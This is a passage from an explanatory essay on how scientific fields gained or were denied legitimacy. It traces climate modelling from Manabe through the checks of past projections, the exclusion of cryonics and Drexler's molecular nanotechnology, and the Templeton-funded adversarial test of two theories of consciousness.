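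In 1956 Phillips published the first general circulation model, a simulation of the large-scale movement of the whole atmosphere. The work won a prize from Britain's Royal Meteorological Society, but some scientists still disliked the method. Edward Lorenz, a leading meteorologist at MIT, complained in the 1960s that a long list of computed numbers "yields little insight" and could be as hard to understand as the weather itself.

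Manabe joined the Weather Bureau's modelling group in the late 1950s. He was interested in carbon dioxide because it affects the planet's heat balance, not because he worried about the future. In 1967 he and Richard Wetherald published the calculation that dealt with Simpson's objection.

Part of the answer needs no computer. Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the heat escaping to space by about 3.7 watts per square metre. The planet then warms until it sends out enough extra heat to restore the balance. Seen from space, the Earth radiates roughly like an object at 255 kelvin, or −18°C, and physicists can calculate how much more such an object radiates for each degree of warming:

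4 × (5.67 × 10⁻⁸) × 255³ ≈ 3.8 watts per square metre

Dividing 3.7 by 3.8 gives a warming of about 1°C if nothing else changes.

Warmer air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat. Manabe and Wetherald averaged the whole atmosphere into a single column of air and calculated how each layer absorbed and emitted radiation. Wherever the air became too warm below and too cold above, they moved heat upwards, as rising air does. They kept the relative humidity constant, so the amount of water vapour increased as the column warmed. They let the column settle with 300 parts per million of carbon dioxide, then with 600, and compared the results.

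In 1967, Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald modelled the effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When water vapour increased as the air warmed, the surface warmed by about 2.4°C, which they rounded to 2°C. When they held the amount of water vapour fixed, it warmed by only about 1.3°C. The model also showed the upper atmosphere cooling. This later helped scientists distinguish warming caused by carbon dioxide from warming caused by a brighter sun, which would heat the air at every height.

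According to the American Institute of Physics's history of climate models, Manabe and Wetherald's calculation of greenhouse warming was the first that experts found plausible. The geochemist Wallace Broecker later said that it convinced him the problem was worth worrying about. Its warming figure was close to Callendar's, so the figure alone cannot explain why the two were received differently. It probably helped that Manabe and Wetherald had included the movement of heat that meteorologists cared about, and that they worked in a government laboratory that other meteorologists respected.

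Others remained cautious. In MIT's *Man's Impact on the Global Environment* (1970), the SCEP participants gave a warming of 2°C for doubled carbon dioxide but said that this figure came from a "relatively primitive" computer model and was very uncertain. They wanted modellers to treat clouds and the exchange of heat between air and sea more realistically.

### The Charney report

In 1979 the US president's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences whether to believe the models. The academy put Charney in charge of a panel whose other members had mostly stayed out of the recent climate debates. Charney had helped to invent the method, but the panel had no model of its own to defend.

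The panel compared the two most complete models. Hansen's predicted about 4°C of warming for doubled carbon dioxide, and Manabe's latest predicted about 2°C. Because both might share a hidden flaw, the panel also checked simpler models that other groups had built differently, and these roughly agreed. The panel settled on 3°C, plus or minus 1.5°C. It reported that it had been "unable to find any overlooked or underestimated physical effects" that would make the warming small.

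The range was a compromise that a few people reached by argument, and it had no statistical basis. It has nevertheless lasted remarkably well.

| Year | Source of the estimate | Warming for doubled carbon dioxide |
|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius | 5–6°C |
| 1938 | Callendar | About 2°C |
| 1967 | Manabe and Wetherald | About 2°C |
| 1979 | Charney's panel | 1.5–4.5°C |
| 2014 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 1.5–4.5°C ("likely") |
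| 2021 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 2.5–4°C ("likely"); 2–5°C ("very likely") |

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "likely" for a chance of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. The estimated range for how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled narrowed in 2021, after barely changing for more than forty years. Clouds were the main reason for the delay, because they can both cool the ground by reflecting sunlight and warm it by trapping heat.

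Scientists still questioned modellers' claims after 1979. Hansen warned publicly in 1988 that serious warming was imminent, but a meeting of climate experts concluded the next year that nobody could yet attribute the recent warming to greenhouse gases with any confidence.

### Comparing models

Climate modelling groups borrowed from one another from the start. The group at the University of California, Los Angeles, was especially open, and its graduates took its computer code to new laboratories. In 1983 the National Center for Atmospheric Research published the full source code of its model with a user's guide, so that outsiders could run it.

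Borrowing code made the field more productive, but it also made agreement between models less convincing, because two models that share code can share its mistakes. Modellers needed a way to find out where their models differed. In a 1989 study, groups from seven countries fed the same change in sea temperature to 14 models. The results agreed well for clear skies, but with clouds included, the models' sensitivity differed by as much as a factor of three.

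Such comparisons became routine. In the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project, which started in 1989, every group ran its model under the same conditions and delivered the same outputs in a standard format. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) later did the same for models that include the oceans. In its standard experiments, groups simulate the preindustrial climate, the twentieth century, and a world where carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year until it doubles. The results go into a shared archive, which more than 1,000 scientists had used by 2007. Many of them had no part in building the models, so a group could not hide its model's failures.

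Governments set up the IPCC in 1988 to review the evidence on climate change for them. Its reports gave modellers deadlines, and before the 2007 report the main groups synchronised their work so they could all run the same experiments in time. Seventeen groups contributed to that report, compared with four for the first. By 2018, 33 groups in 16 countries were taking part in the next round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Some modellers fought hard for their own models before they agreed on numbers that everyone found plausible.

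A panel that needs agreement may settle on whatever its members can all accept and play down the extremes. Published disagreements over clouds partly guard against this, as does evidence from outside the models. In 1992 two scientists used evidence from the last ice age and from a warm period in the age of the dinosaurs to estimate how much carbon dioxide warms the climate. They found that doubling it would cause about 2°C of warming, which was within the modellers' range.

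### Checking the old projections

The best test of a climate projection is to compare it with what later happens, and by the late 2010s enough time had passed to do this. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with what happened between each one's publication and 2017, or the end of the projection if that came sooner.

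Ten of the 17 projections matched the measured warming to within the margin of error. Four projected too much warming and three too little, so the errors did not lean strongly towards overestimation.

A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because people burned more or less fuel than the modeller assumed. Hausfather and colleagues separated these by dividing the warming by the change in "forcing", the extra heat that human activity traps, in watts per square metre. They then multiplied by 3.7, the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide:

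implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose that a model projected 0.8°C of warming from an extra 1.6 watts per square metre of forcing, but the forcing rose by only 1.2 watts and the temperature by 0.6°C. The projection was a third too high because the modeller overestimated emissions. The model's physics was right, because warming was 0.5°C per watt in both the model and the real world, which implies 1.85°C of warming per doubling of CO2.

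By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the measurements. Hansen's main 1988 scenario was among them. It had projected too much warming because it assumed more forcing than actually occurred.

This is strong evidence, because nobody can adjust a model to fit temperatures that have not happened yet. However, one of the paper's four authors, Gavin Schmidt, runs the NASA institute where Hansen built his models, although the team published its data and code for anyone to check. The test also covers only global average temperature, not rainfall or regional climates, where models often disagree. Some early successes involved luck, because two errors in several 1970s models roughly cancelled. Leaving out the oceans' slow uptake of heat made the models warm too fast, and leaving out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide made them warm too slowly.

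RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, cited the result as a reason to be confident that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". This is fair for global temperature, because the models' physics matched observations more often than their raw projections did.

### Tuning

The most serious scientific objection to climate models is that modellers adjust them. A model's grid cells are far larger than a cloud, so modellers represent clouds with formulas that contain adjustable numbers. They choose values that physics and observation allow and that make the simulated present-day climate look like the real one. A critic can reasonably ask whether a model with enough adjustable numbers could give any answer its maker wanted.

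Early models that combined the atmosphere and the oceans deserved this criticism. They drifted into unrealistic climates, and many modellers, including Manabe, corrected them by adding or removing heat at the sea surface, which violated the laws of physics. Some colleagues called these adjustments fudge factors. By 1999 a few groups could run their models for centuries without these corrections, and the results were not very different. In a 2014 survey, two-thirds of groups had rejected the technique.

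Modellers also found that they could not adjust their models to fit everything. In the 1970s the CLIMAP project used seabed sediments to estimate that tropical seas had been only about 1°C cooler in the last ice age. No one could get a model to match this while keeping the mountains as cold as geologists said they had been. The models looked wrong for nearly twenty years, until researchers studying corals and Andean ice found that the tropics had cooled by about 3°C or more, roughly as the models had calculated. If tuning could produce any result, the modellers would have matched the CLIMAP figure long before.

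The same argument counts against the models elsewhere. Fossils show that dinosaurs lived in a warm Alaska about a hundred million years ago, when the air held several times as much carbon dioxide as today. When the American Institute of Physics last described the problem, no model had reproduced that warmth. Tuning also gave modellers some freedom in simulating the twentieth century. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with a stronger response to carbon dioxide tended to assume more cooling from pollution particles, so models with quite different sensitivities could fit the same past warming.

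A match with past temperatures is weaker evidence than a successful forecast. But nobody, including the critics, has built a model that roughly reproduces the present climate and does not warm when carbon dioxide is added, even though people can now try thousands of combinations of settings on ordinary computers.

### The stolen emails

In November 2009, shortly before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone put more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit online. Critics seized on a 1999 message in which Phil Jones, one of the unit's leading scientists, described using a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings. These estimates had stopped matching thermometer readings after about 1960, and Jones had joined thermometer readings to the tree-ring curve for a graph on the cover of a report.

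Several inquiries in 2010 found no evidence that scientists at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit had faked results. The most thorough, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, did find that a graph the unit supplied for a 1999 World Meteorological Organization report was misleading, and that the unit had been too reluctant to share its data. The field lost some trust because of that reluctance, and the modellers' habit of publishing code and results seems wiser by comparison.

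The emails did not change the scientific case, because the unit studied past temperatures and other groups had made their own records. Russell's team wrote a program that produced a similar curve from public weather-station data in under two days. Richard Muller, a physicist who distrusted the existing records, started a new one called Berkeley Earth, with some of the money coming from a foundation of Charles Koch, whose company refines oil. Muller found essentially the same warming as the existing records, and Hausfather and colleagues used Berkeley Earth as one of their five temperature records.

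Some critics say that governments pay climate scientists to find warming. The early history is evidence against this, because the military sponsors wanted weather forecasts and had not asked about carbon dioxide when Manabe produced his first results on it.

### Accepted but exposed

By the mid-2020s climate modelling had full scientific legitimacy. In September 2025 the US National Academies concluded that the evidence of harm from human greenhouse gases was beyond scientific dispute. The Climatic Research Unit, which has only about fifteen researchers and students, receives funding from research councils, government departments, charities and companies, according to the University of East Anglia's *About the Climatic Research Unit*.

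American modellers depend much more on one funder, the federal government. The Trump administration proposed in its 2026 budget to close the research office that runs the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory, where Manabe worked. In December 2025 it announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, which the White House budget director called a source of "climate alarmism". In January 2026 Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to federal science. Governments in Europe, Japan and elsewhere pay for their own modelling centres, so the field would survive the loss of any one American laboratory.

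## Why were cryonics and molecular nanotechnology shut out?

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both depend on machines that nobody has built, so their advocates had nothing like the daily forecasts that helped weather modellers prove themselves. Muehlhauser suspects that the advocates' early publicity and disparaging remarks also led scientists in neighbouring fields to turn against them and shut them out, but he is unsure whether this changed the outcome.

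### Freezing the dead

Robert Ettinger, an American physics teacher, made cryonics famous with his 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality*, which proposed freezing the dead until medicine could revive them. According to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, he expected freezing to damage the brain but thought "huge surgeon-machines" might eventually repair it, perhaps over centuries.

In 1967 the Cryonics Society of California froze its first person, James Bedford. According to Inside Science, the team injected antifreeze into his arteries without draining his blood and packed him in dry ice. Staff at Alcor, a cryonics organisation that later received his body, examined it in 1991. The ice cubes around him still had sharp corners, so he had never thawed, but this is not evidence about the state of his brain.

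About 250 people had been cryopreserved by 2012, according to a Cryonics Institute figure quoted in CMAJ. TORCH's *The stakes of deathlessness* puts Alcor's prices at $80,000 to $200,000.

### Building atom by atom

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers", tiny devices that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where a designer wanted. He said assemblers could build almost anything the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers. Drexler called this nanotechnology, but people now call it molecular nanotechnology because the original word covers much else.

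Drexler's case for the power of such machines rests on their size. If engineers shrink a moving part by a factor of a million, he argued, it can move a million times as often. An arm that makes one movement a second would then make a million. Suppose that the small arm consists of a million atoms and adds one atom per movement. It would handle its own weight in

1,000,000 atoms ÷ 1,000,000 atoms per second = 1 second.

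Drexler expected molecular manufacturing to transform the economy because no ordinary factory can match it. He also warned that self-copying machines could threaten life on Earth.

### The cryobiologists' ban

Cryobiologists study how cold affects living things, and their work includes storing blood cells and embryos. Muehlhauser's account of their quarrel with cryonicists relies mainly on *Cold War* (1991) by Mike Darwin, a leading cryonicist who warns readers that one of the "generals" wrote this history. Some of Darwin's stories have weak support. For example, his source for the claim that a president of the Society for Cryobiology threatened a manufacturer with a boycott if it kept selling storage vessels to cryonicists is an unnamed manager.

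In Darwin's telling, cryobiologists and cryonicists began on fairly good terms. Arthur Rowe, later the editor of the society's journal, gave a New York cryonics group practical advice on freezing its first patient in 1968. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took the group's money for research on rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. Around 1970, colleagues pressed Karow and other scientists to leave a cryonics advisory board. Rowe became known for saying that reviving a frozen person would be like turning hamburger back into a cow.

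In 1979 news broke that the Cryonics Society of California had let nine bodies thaw in a cemetery vault, which gave cryobiologists a good reason to keep their distance. One of Darwin's informants instead traced the ban to a slide show on cryonics that Darwin gave to about 15 people at the Society for Cryobiology's 1981 meeting. Rumours spread that he had shown corpses' heads being cut off, which Darwin denies.

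In July 1982, the president of the Society for Cryobiology tried to pass new bylaws at a meeting without a quorum. Jerry Leaf, a cryonicist member, objected and forced a postal ballot, which the cryonicists lost heavily, according to their own magazine, *Cryonics* (1983). Under the resulting clause in the society's *Bylaws* (1995), the governors could refuse or expel, by a two-thirds vote, anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation".

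The ban also affected research that had nothing to do with reviving the dead. In 1985 the board refused, by ten votes with one abstention, to publish two abstracts on cooling dogs and replacing their blood. It was judging the researchers rather than their work. The board's stated reason was that publication would harm the society, although the cryonicists had agreed to leave out their affiliations and funders.

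In a letter to the society's lawyer, the cryobiologist Peter Mazur, one of its directors, gave several reasons for such decisions. He thought cryonics had no scientific validity, disliked the press attention, and objected to cryonicists charging their clients. He also feared that real cryobiologists would leave. He did not worry much about people who privately believed in cryonics but otherwise behaved like normal cryobiologists.

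Darwin's dates fit only part of Muehlhauser's account. Ettinger's popular book came before any serious research by cryonicists. But Darwin says cryonicists answered their critics mildly until the mid-1980s, several years after the ban, and became aggressive in response to it. Darwin had reason to make his side look patient, and he sent the society a letter about its accusations of fraud in April 1982. Even so, the best available history gives little support to the idea that cryonicists' insults caused their exclusion.

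Cryonicists were sometimes right on technical points. On Australian television in 1990, the embryo researcher Alan Trounson told Darwin that ice forms inside the cells of people frozen by cryonicists and destroys those cells. Darwin replied by citing Mazur's own published work, which shows that slowly cooled cells lose their water before it can freeze inside them. In human lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, ice forms inside the cell only when cooling is faster than about 40°C a minute. Cryonicists cooled their patients at about 3.5°C an hour, or 0.06°C a minute, which is almost 700 times slower. But ice still forms between the cells, and drying out harms them too, so Darwin's point does not show that anyone could repair a frozen brain.

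### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's main opponent was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon. Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. But by 2001 he was arguing in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. He thought their "fingers" would be too fat to control every atom in a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

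*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) printed four letters between the two men in the chemists' magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. Drexler replied that his designs did not have the fingers Smalley described. They would move whole reactive molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. He compared his designs to enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in living cells.

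Smalley then objected to the comparison with enzymes. Enzymes work in water, he argued, and machines that need water cannot make steel, silicon crystals or most other modern materials. If the machines worked without water, Drexler would have to describe a kind of chemistry that had eluded chemists for centuries.

Drexler answered that assemblers would work like a factory, with conveyors and positioning arms that bring molecules together in the right places and keep unwanted ones apart. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the reactions that would work reliably made up "a very, very short list".

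A small calculation shows why reliability matters so much. If a product needs 1,000 reactions in a row and each goes right 99% of the time, the chance of a flawless product is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004, or about one in 23,000.

If only one reaction in a billion goes wrong, a product that needs a million reactions will be flawless 99.9% of the time. Based on calculations in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler claimed that the reactions would be as reliable as computer switches, and he planned for spare parts to cover failures. Smalley expected far more errors. Only experiments could settle the disagreement, and neither man had the experimental results needed to do so.

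The exchange ended badly, with Smalley writing to Drexler that "You and people around you have scared our children". Nearly half of the best essays he had read from Texas schoolchildren assumed that self-replicating robots were possible. He also believed that fear of such machines threatened public support for nanotechnology. His profession therefore had an interest in proving Drexler wrong, just as the Edinburgh anatomists had an interest in disproving phrenology. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, argue that the magazine shared the blame, because such media reduced many uncertainties to a dispute between two camps.

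Drexler had not been tactful either. MIT Technology Review describes him opening a speech at his own institute's conference by praising rudeness as a way to advance science, then harshly attacking his critics. In his open letter *Dear Mr. President*, he told policy makers that they need not defer to "narrow technical experts", though many of the people he needed to persuade were experts of that kind.

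Drexler published his first technical paper on molecular nanotechnology in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, *Engines of Creation*. But he did not publish the detailed engineering case, *Nanosystems*, until 1992, and by then many chemists had already encountered the idea as a story about robots.

### Who kept the word

Other scientists had never used "nanotechnology" only in Drexler's sense. In a magazine debate, Simson Garfinkel (1990) pointed out that the word already meant very different things to different people, including the director of a Cornell University laboratory that made tiny structures. The US government adopted the broader meaning. President Bill Clinton announced a national nanotechnology initiative in 2000, and by 2004 federal agencies were spending about $1 billion a year on it. Most of the money went to chemistry,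 materials and electronics.

In December 2003, the month the debate was printed, President George W. Bush signed a law that strengthened the initiative. It ordered the National Academies to study the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules fall into place on their own. Drexler had been asking for a review of molecular manufacturing, in which machines put the molecules in place. In the journal *Nanotechnology*, Drexler (2004) accused a coalition of funders of narrowing the term "nanotechnology" to exclude his programme.

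The resulting 2006 report did look at Drexler's ideas. It said nobody could yet predict the speed or error rates of the machines he proposed, and recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments. The New Atlantis later reported that the federal government had not funded even these exploratory experiments.

Drexler's publicity probably helped win money that went to others. An article in The New Atlantis (2004) argued that politicians who voted for nanotechnology thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing. *The Once & Future Nano King* (McCray, 2013) describes how Drexler dropped the word "nanotechnology" in favour of "atomically precise manufacturing", which meant much the same as his original programme.

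Cryobiologists likewise kept working on the cooling of whole organs, a problem that cryonicists cared about. From the early 1980s Gregory Fahy, who served as the Society for Cryobiology's treasurer, developed vitrification, which uses so much antifreeze that tissue hardens like glass without forming ice. Cryonics organisations adopted the method for their patients. Vitrifying a kidney for transplant is scientifically respectable, and most scientists object only to using the technique on a dead person's brain.

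### Bad manners or weak claims?

The simpler explanation is that reviving the dead and building assemblers may not be feasible, and the way chemists treated mainstream nanotechnology gives this some support. Clinton promised that nanotechnology would bring the next industrial revolution long before anyone could show one, but chemists did not hold this against the funded researchers, whose laboratories produced new materials every year. Publicity before results therefore seems to harm a field mainly when the results do not follow.

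Work on DNA structures shows what a slower start could look like. The chemist Ned Seeman spent about twenty years learning to build shapes out of DNA, mostly with few others in the field. Many more groups joined in the early 2000s, once the tools worked well. Seeman gave other scientists something to copy before the idea became famous. But DNA assembles itself in water, as Smalley thought such molecules must, so Seeman may have done better than Drexler because he had an easier problem.

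Cryonicists also faced difficulty because they were selling a service. Darwin compares them with people paralysed by spinal injuries, who in the 1970s raised money for research into a cure when most doctors thought one impossible. Researchers gladly took that money, but the patients did not ask doctors to treat anyone differently in the meantime, whereas cryonicists were already freezing people. Several cryobiologists told cryonicists that the objections would stop if they gave up freezing people and paid for research instead. But the movement had little money for research, and in 1974 it turned down a cryobiologist's proposal to test its methods.

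Some cryobiologists also disliked the goal itself. Harold Meryman, the president who tried to pass the bylaws without a quorum, had written in 1978 that he found the goal of freezing humans "deeply disturbing", so a successful experiment might not have changed his mind.

The feasibility of cryonics also depends partly on that of molecular nanotechnology. Ralph Merkle, an advocate of both, puts the chance that cryonics will work at 85% or more in Merkle, in *Will Cryonics Work?*. This figure assumes a good preservation, the arrival of molecular nanotechnology and revival techniques roughly as expected, and no disastrous future for society. Someone who gave each of these three assumptions an even chance, independently of the others, would get

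0.85 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 11%.

In *The case for cryonics*, published in a mainstream ethics journal, Moen (2015) argues more modestly that cryonics has a small but not negligible chance of working. That may be reason enough for a dying person to pay for the procedure, but it is a poor reason for a scientific society to endorse it.

Neighbouring fields rejected cryonics and molecular nanotechnology without a decisive test, because none was possible. Chemists and cryobiologists were therefore partly reacting to the advocates and their associates, and the rejected dog abstracts are the clearest example of unfairness. Better conduct might have won the advocates a few more colleagues and grants, but probably not acceptance, because they would still have had no revived animal or assembler to show.

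### What has changed since

Organ preservation has advanced considerably. In 2023 researchers at the University of Minnesota stored rat kidneys in a glass-like state for up to 100 days, then warmed them evenly by using a magnetic field to heat tiny iron oxide particles in the blood vessels. The transplanted kidneys kept alive rats that had no other kidney. Scaling this up is hard because the time heat takes to pass through an object grows with the square of its width. A human brain is roughly ten times as wide as a rat kidney, so heat would take about a hundred times as long to pass through it.

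Results with brains are more limited. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a charity, gave a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that an electron microscope could show the connections between its nerve cells. The method begins with a chemical fixative that kills the tissue, so it could at best save information for a future computer to read. That year Nectome, a company that hoped to offer the method to dying people, attracted wide publicity. Within weeks the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ended an arrangement under which one of its professors had been working with the company on a research grant. In 2025 researchers in Germany reported that slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, recovered much of their electrical activity after vitrification. Nobody has revived a whole mammal from such temperatures.

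The Society for Cryobiology softened its position before the best organ results appeared, so those results cannot have caused the change. It lifted its ban on cryonicists joining in December 2017, but the following year it called storing a body for later revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science". Alcor's magazine, Cryonics (2018), described the society as "No Longer Openly Hostile".

Research on placing single atoms has also advanced, mostly under other names. Physicists at the University of New South Wales put individual phosphorus atoms into silicon to make parts for quantum computers, and governments fund this work without endorsing Drexler's programme. CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company that shares more of Drexler's aims, reported in 2025 that it had used specially designed molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off a silicon tip in a controlled way. This is the kind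 of positioned reaction that Drexler and Smalley argued about, and it works for at least one kind of atom on one material. Nobody has yet demonstrated the many different reactions an assembler would need, each reliable enough to repeat millions of times.

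## What happened when consciousness researchers tested rival theories together?

Supporters of two rival theories of consciousness agreed to test their ideas together, whereas Drexler and Smalley only argued by letter. They began planning in 2018 and later wrote down which results would count against each theory. Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the feeling of pain or the look of a rainbow. Some philosophers call it an illusion, but few people doubt that it exists, so consciousness researchers had an easier start than parapsychologists.

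### A taboo fades

For much of the twentieth century, most psychologists avoided studying consciousness. Behaviourists wanted them to study only what people do, since nobody can observe another person's feelings. *An open-access multi-site fMRI dataset for investigating conscious visual perception* briefly describes how this changed. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers found that patients with certain brain injuries could respond to things they did not consciously see. In the 1990s, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in the brain, let researchers study consciousness in healthy people too, and the taboo weakened.

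Famous scientists also helped. In 1990 Francis Crick, who had shared a Nobel Prize for the structure of DNA, published a paper with the neuroscientist Christof Koch that looked for a theory of consciousness in the workings of the brain. This fits Frickel and Gross's claim that high-status scholars often start movements, since Crick had little to lose by taking up an unfashionable subject. Gomez-Marin and Seth write in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness* (2025) that the study of consciousness became an orthodox field only three decades ago.

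Other scientists therefore accepted the question long before researchers agreed on an answer. According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, a 2022 review listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and a looser count in 2024 found more than 200. Researchers seldom tested them against one another. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, cite a survey that found that only 35% of experiments set out to test a theory's predictions, 7% tested more than one theory, and 15% ended up challenging a theory.

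### Templeton's money

Universities and public agencies were already funding consciousness research when the Templeton World Charity Foundation began funding it. *'Outlandish' competition seeks the brain's source of consciousness* (Reardon, 2019) describes the foundation as best known for funding research where science and religion meet. Its programme officer Dawid Potgieter talked to consciousness researchers after a meeting on open science in 2017. He found that nearly all of them praised their own theories, according to Science Focus' *Consciousness*.

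The Templeton World Charity Foundation committed $20 million to as many as five large projects, in which supporters of rival theories would design experiments together. That equals Muehlhauser's highest guess for the early spending that did much to establish bioethics, but consciousness research already had academic posts and journals. The foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* lists six workshops between 2018 and 2021 at which researchers looked for such experiments. The first funded project had a budget of $5 million and planned for more than 500 volunteers, or roughly $10,000 per volunteer.

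The foundation also gave money to the Center for Open Science, a charity that promotes transparent research, to fund 30 to 75 smaller studies of consciousness. Most grants were to be between $15,000 and $20,000. A later call offered to fund up to 15 more projects.

Other private donors play a smaller part in the field. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research runs a programme on brain, mind and consciousness named after the Azrieli Foundation, a Canadian charity, and has supported the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Koch works with the Tiny Blue Dot Foundation in California.

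### Two theories

Stanislas Dehaene, a neuroscientist at the Collège de France, and his colleagues developed the global neuronal workspace theory. They hold that many parts of the brain process information unconsciously, and that a person becomes aware of something when a network of regions amplifies the information and broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. They call the sudden amplification "ignition". They think the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays an especially large part in this network.

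Giulio Tononi of the University of Wisconsin started from features of experience, such as its unity and the way each experience differs from every other, and asked what kind of physical system could have them. His answer, integrated information theory, identifies consciousness with a system's power to affect itself as a whole. A quantity called phi measures how much of that power would disappear if one treated the system as separate parts, so a system whose two halves never affect each other has a phi of zero. Supporters expect phi to be highest towards the back of the brain, where neurons form a dense grid.

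Phi depends on how a system is built and not on how cleverly it behaves. The theory therefore implies that some very simple systems, perhaps including plants, are slightly conscious. Many researchers find this absurd, and some think no experiment could check it.

### Fixing the predictions

The planning began at a workshop in Seattle in March 2018. Three researchers who backed neither theory, Lucia Melloni, Liad Mudrik and Michael Pitts, led the project. Dehaene represented the workspace theory, and Tononi, Koch and the neurologist Melanie Boly represented integrated information theory. Together they agreed on the experiment, the predictions and what result would count as a failure of each theory. They preregistered all of this, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*.

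Volunteers saw faces, objects, letters and made-up letters, which faced left, right or forward and stayed visible for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button when one of two particular targets appeared. The analysis focused on pictures irrelevant to the current task, because brain activity during a search for a target may reflect the search rather than the experience of seeing.

As Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report in *Nature*, 256 people took part:

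- 120 lay in fMRI scanners, which show fairly precisely where activity occurs but are slow.
- 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and follows activity from one millisecond to the next.
- 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls, which gave the most direct recordings but only from the places where the electrodes happened to be.

At least two laboratories collected data with each method. For fMRI and MEG, the analysts used a third of the data to settle their analysis procedure, then applied it unchanged to the rest.

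The theories' supporters were not supposed to collect or analyse the data, but the separation was not quite complete. The team, called the Cogitate Consortium, names Boly in its list of contributions both as a supporter of integrated information theory and as head of the Wisconsin site that recorded some of the patients. Any resulting bias should have favoured integrated information theory, which still failed one of its main tests.

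### What failed

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global neuronal workspace theory | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Best at the back, and the front adds nothing | The front must represent it too | Both regions represented the type of picture, but mostly only the back represented which way it faced |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | The back stays active throughout | The front responds briefly when the picture appears and when it disappears | Some sites at the back stayed active; the front responded only when pictures appeared |
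| Which areas become synchronised? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | The front and the picture-processing areas, briefly | Neither pattern appeared on the measure agreed in advance |

The worst result for the workspace theory came when the pictures disappeared. The viewer's experience changes at that moment, so the workspace should update. None of the 655 electrodes in the chosen prefrontal areas showed the predicted pair of responses, one when a picture appeared and one when it disappeared. At each of them, a different pattern explained the data more than three times as well. The analysis did find the predicted pattern at ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it.

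Ferrante and colleagues also tried to work out from the electrode recordings whether a person was seeing a face or an object. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right more than 95% of the time with signals from the back of the brain and about 70% with signals from the prefrontal cortex. But they found little trace there of which way a face was pointing, although the volunteers could plainly see it.

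Integrated information theory failed mainly on synchronisation. Its supporters expected areas at the back of the brain to stay synchronised, mostly at high frequencies, for as long as a picture remained in view. Electrodes in patients' brains recorded only brief synchronisation at low frequencies. This failure is less decisive because the patients had just 12 electrodes in the earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, but the magnetic recordings showed no sustained synchronisation either.

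The theory passed the test about duration, but the test was easy to pass because the agreed rules required sustained activity for only one feature of the picture, such as its type. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain, and only 8 of the 53 that responded especially to faces, stayed active for as long as the picture was shown. Information about which way a face pointed faded after half a second.

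Another measure of connection, outside the agreed test, did show brief links between the prefrontal cortex and the picture-processing areas at the time workspace theorists had predicted. In an ordinary study, they might have reported this as a success. Because they had committed to a different measure, it counts only as a lead for the next experiment.

The volunteers saw every picture clearly, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. Critics could say that it tracked how the brain processes pictures, not consciousness. Ferrante and colleagues answer that they were looking for failures. If a proposed mechanism is missing while someone is clearly having an experience, the experience does not need it. This logic is sound, but the successful predictions are weak evidence for the theories, because ordinary picture processing could have produced the same results.

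A harder problem is that the experiment tested where in the brain each theory places consciousness rather than the theory's central idea. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledged that either central idea is difficult to test directly, and that a theorist could change the proposed brain areas and keep the rest of the theory. They gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence themselves.

### The pseudoscience letter

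Melloni announced the first results at a conference in New York in June 2023. At the same conference, Koch conceded his 1998 bet with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the brain's signature of consciousness within 25 years.

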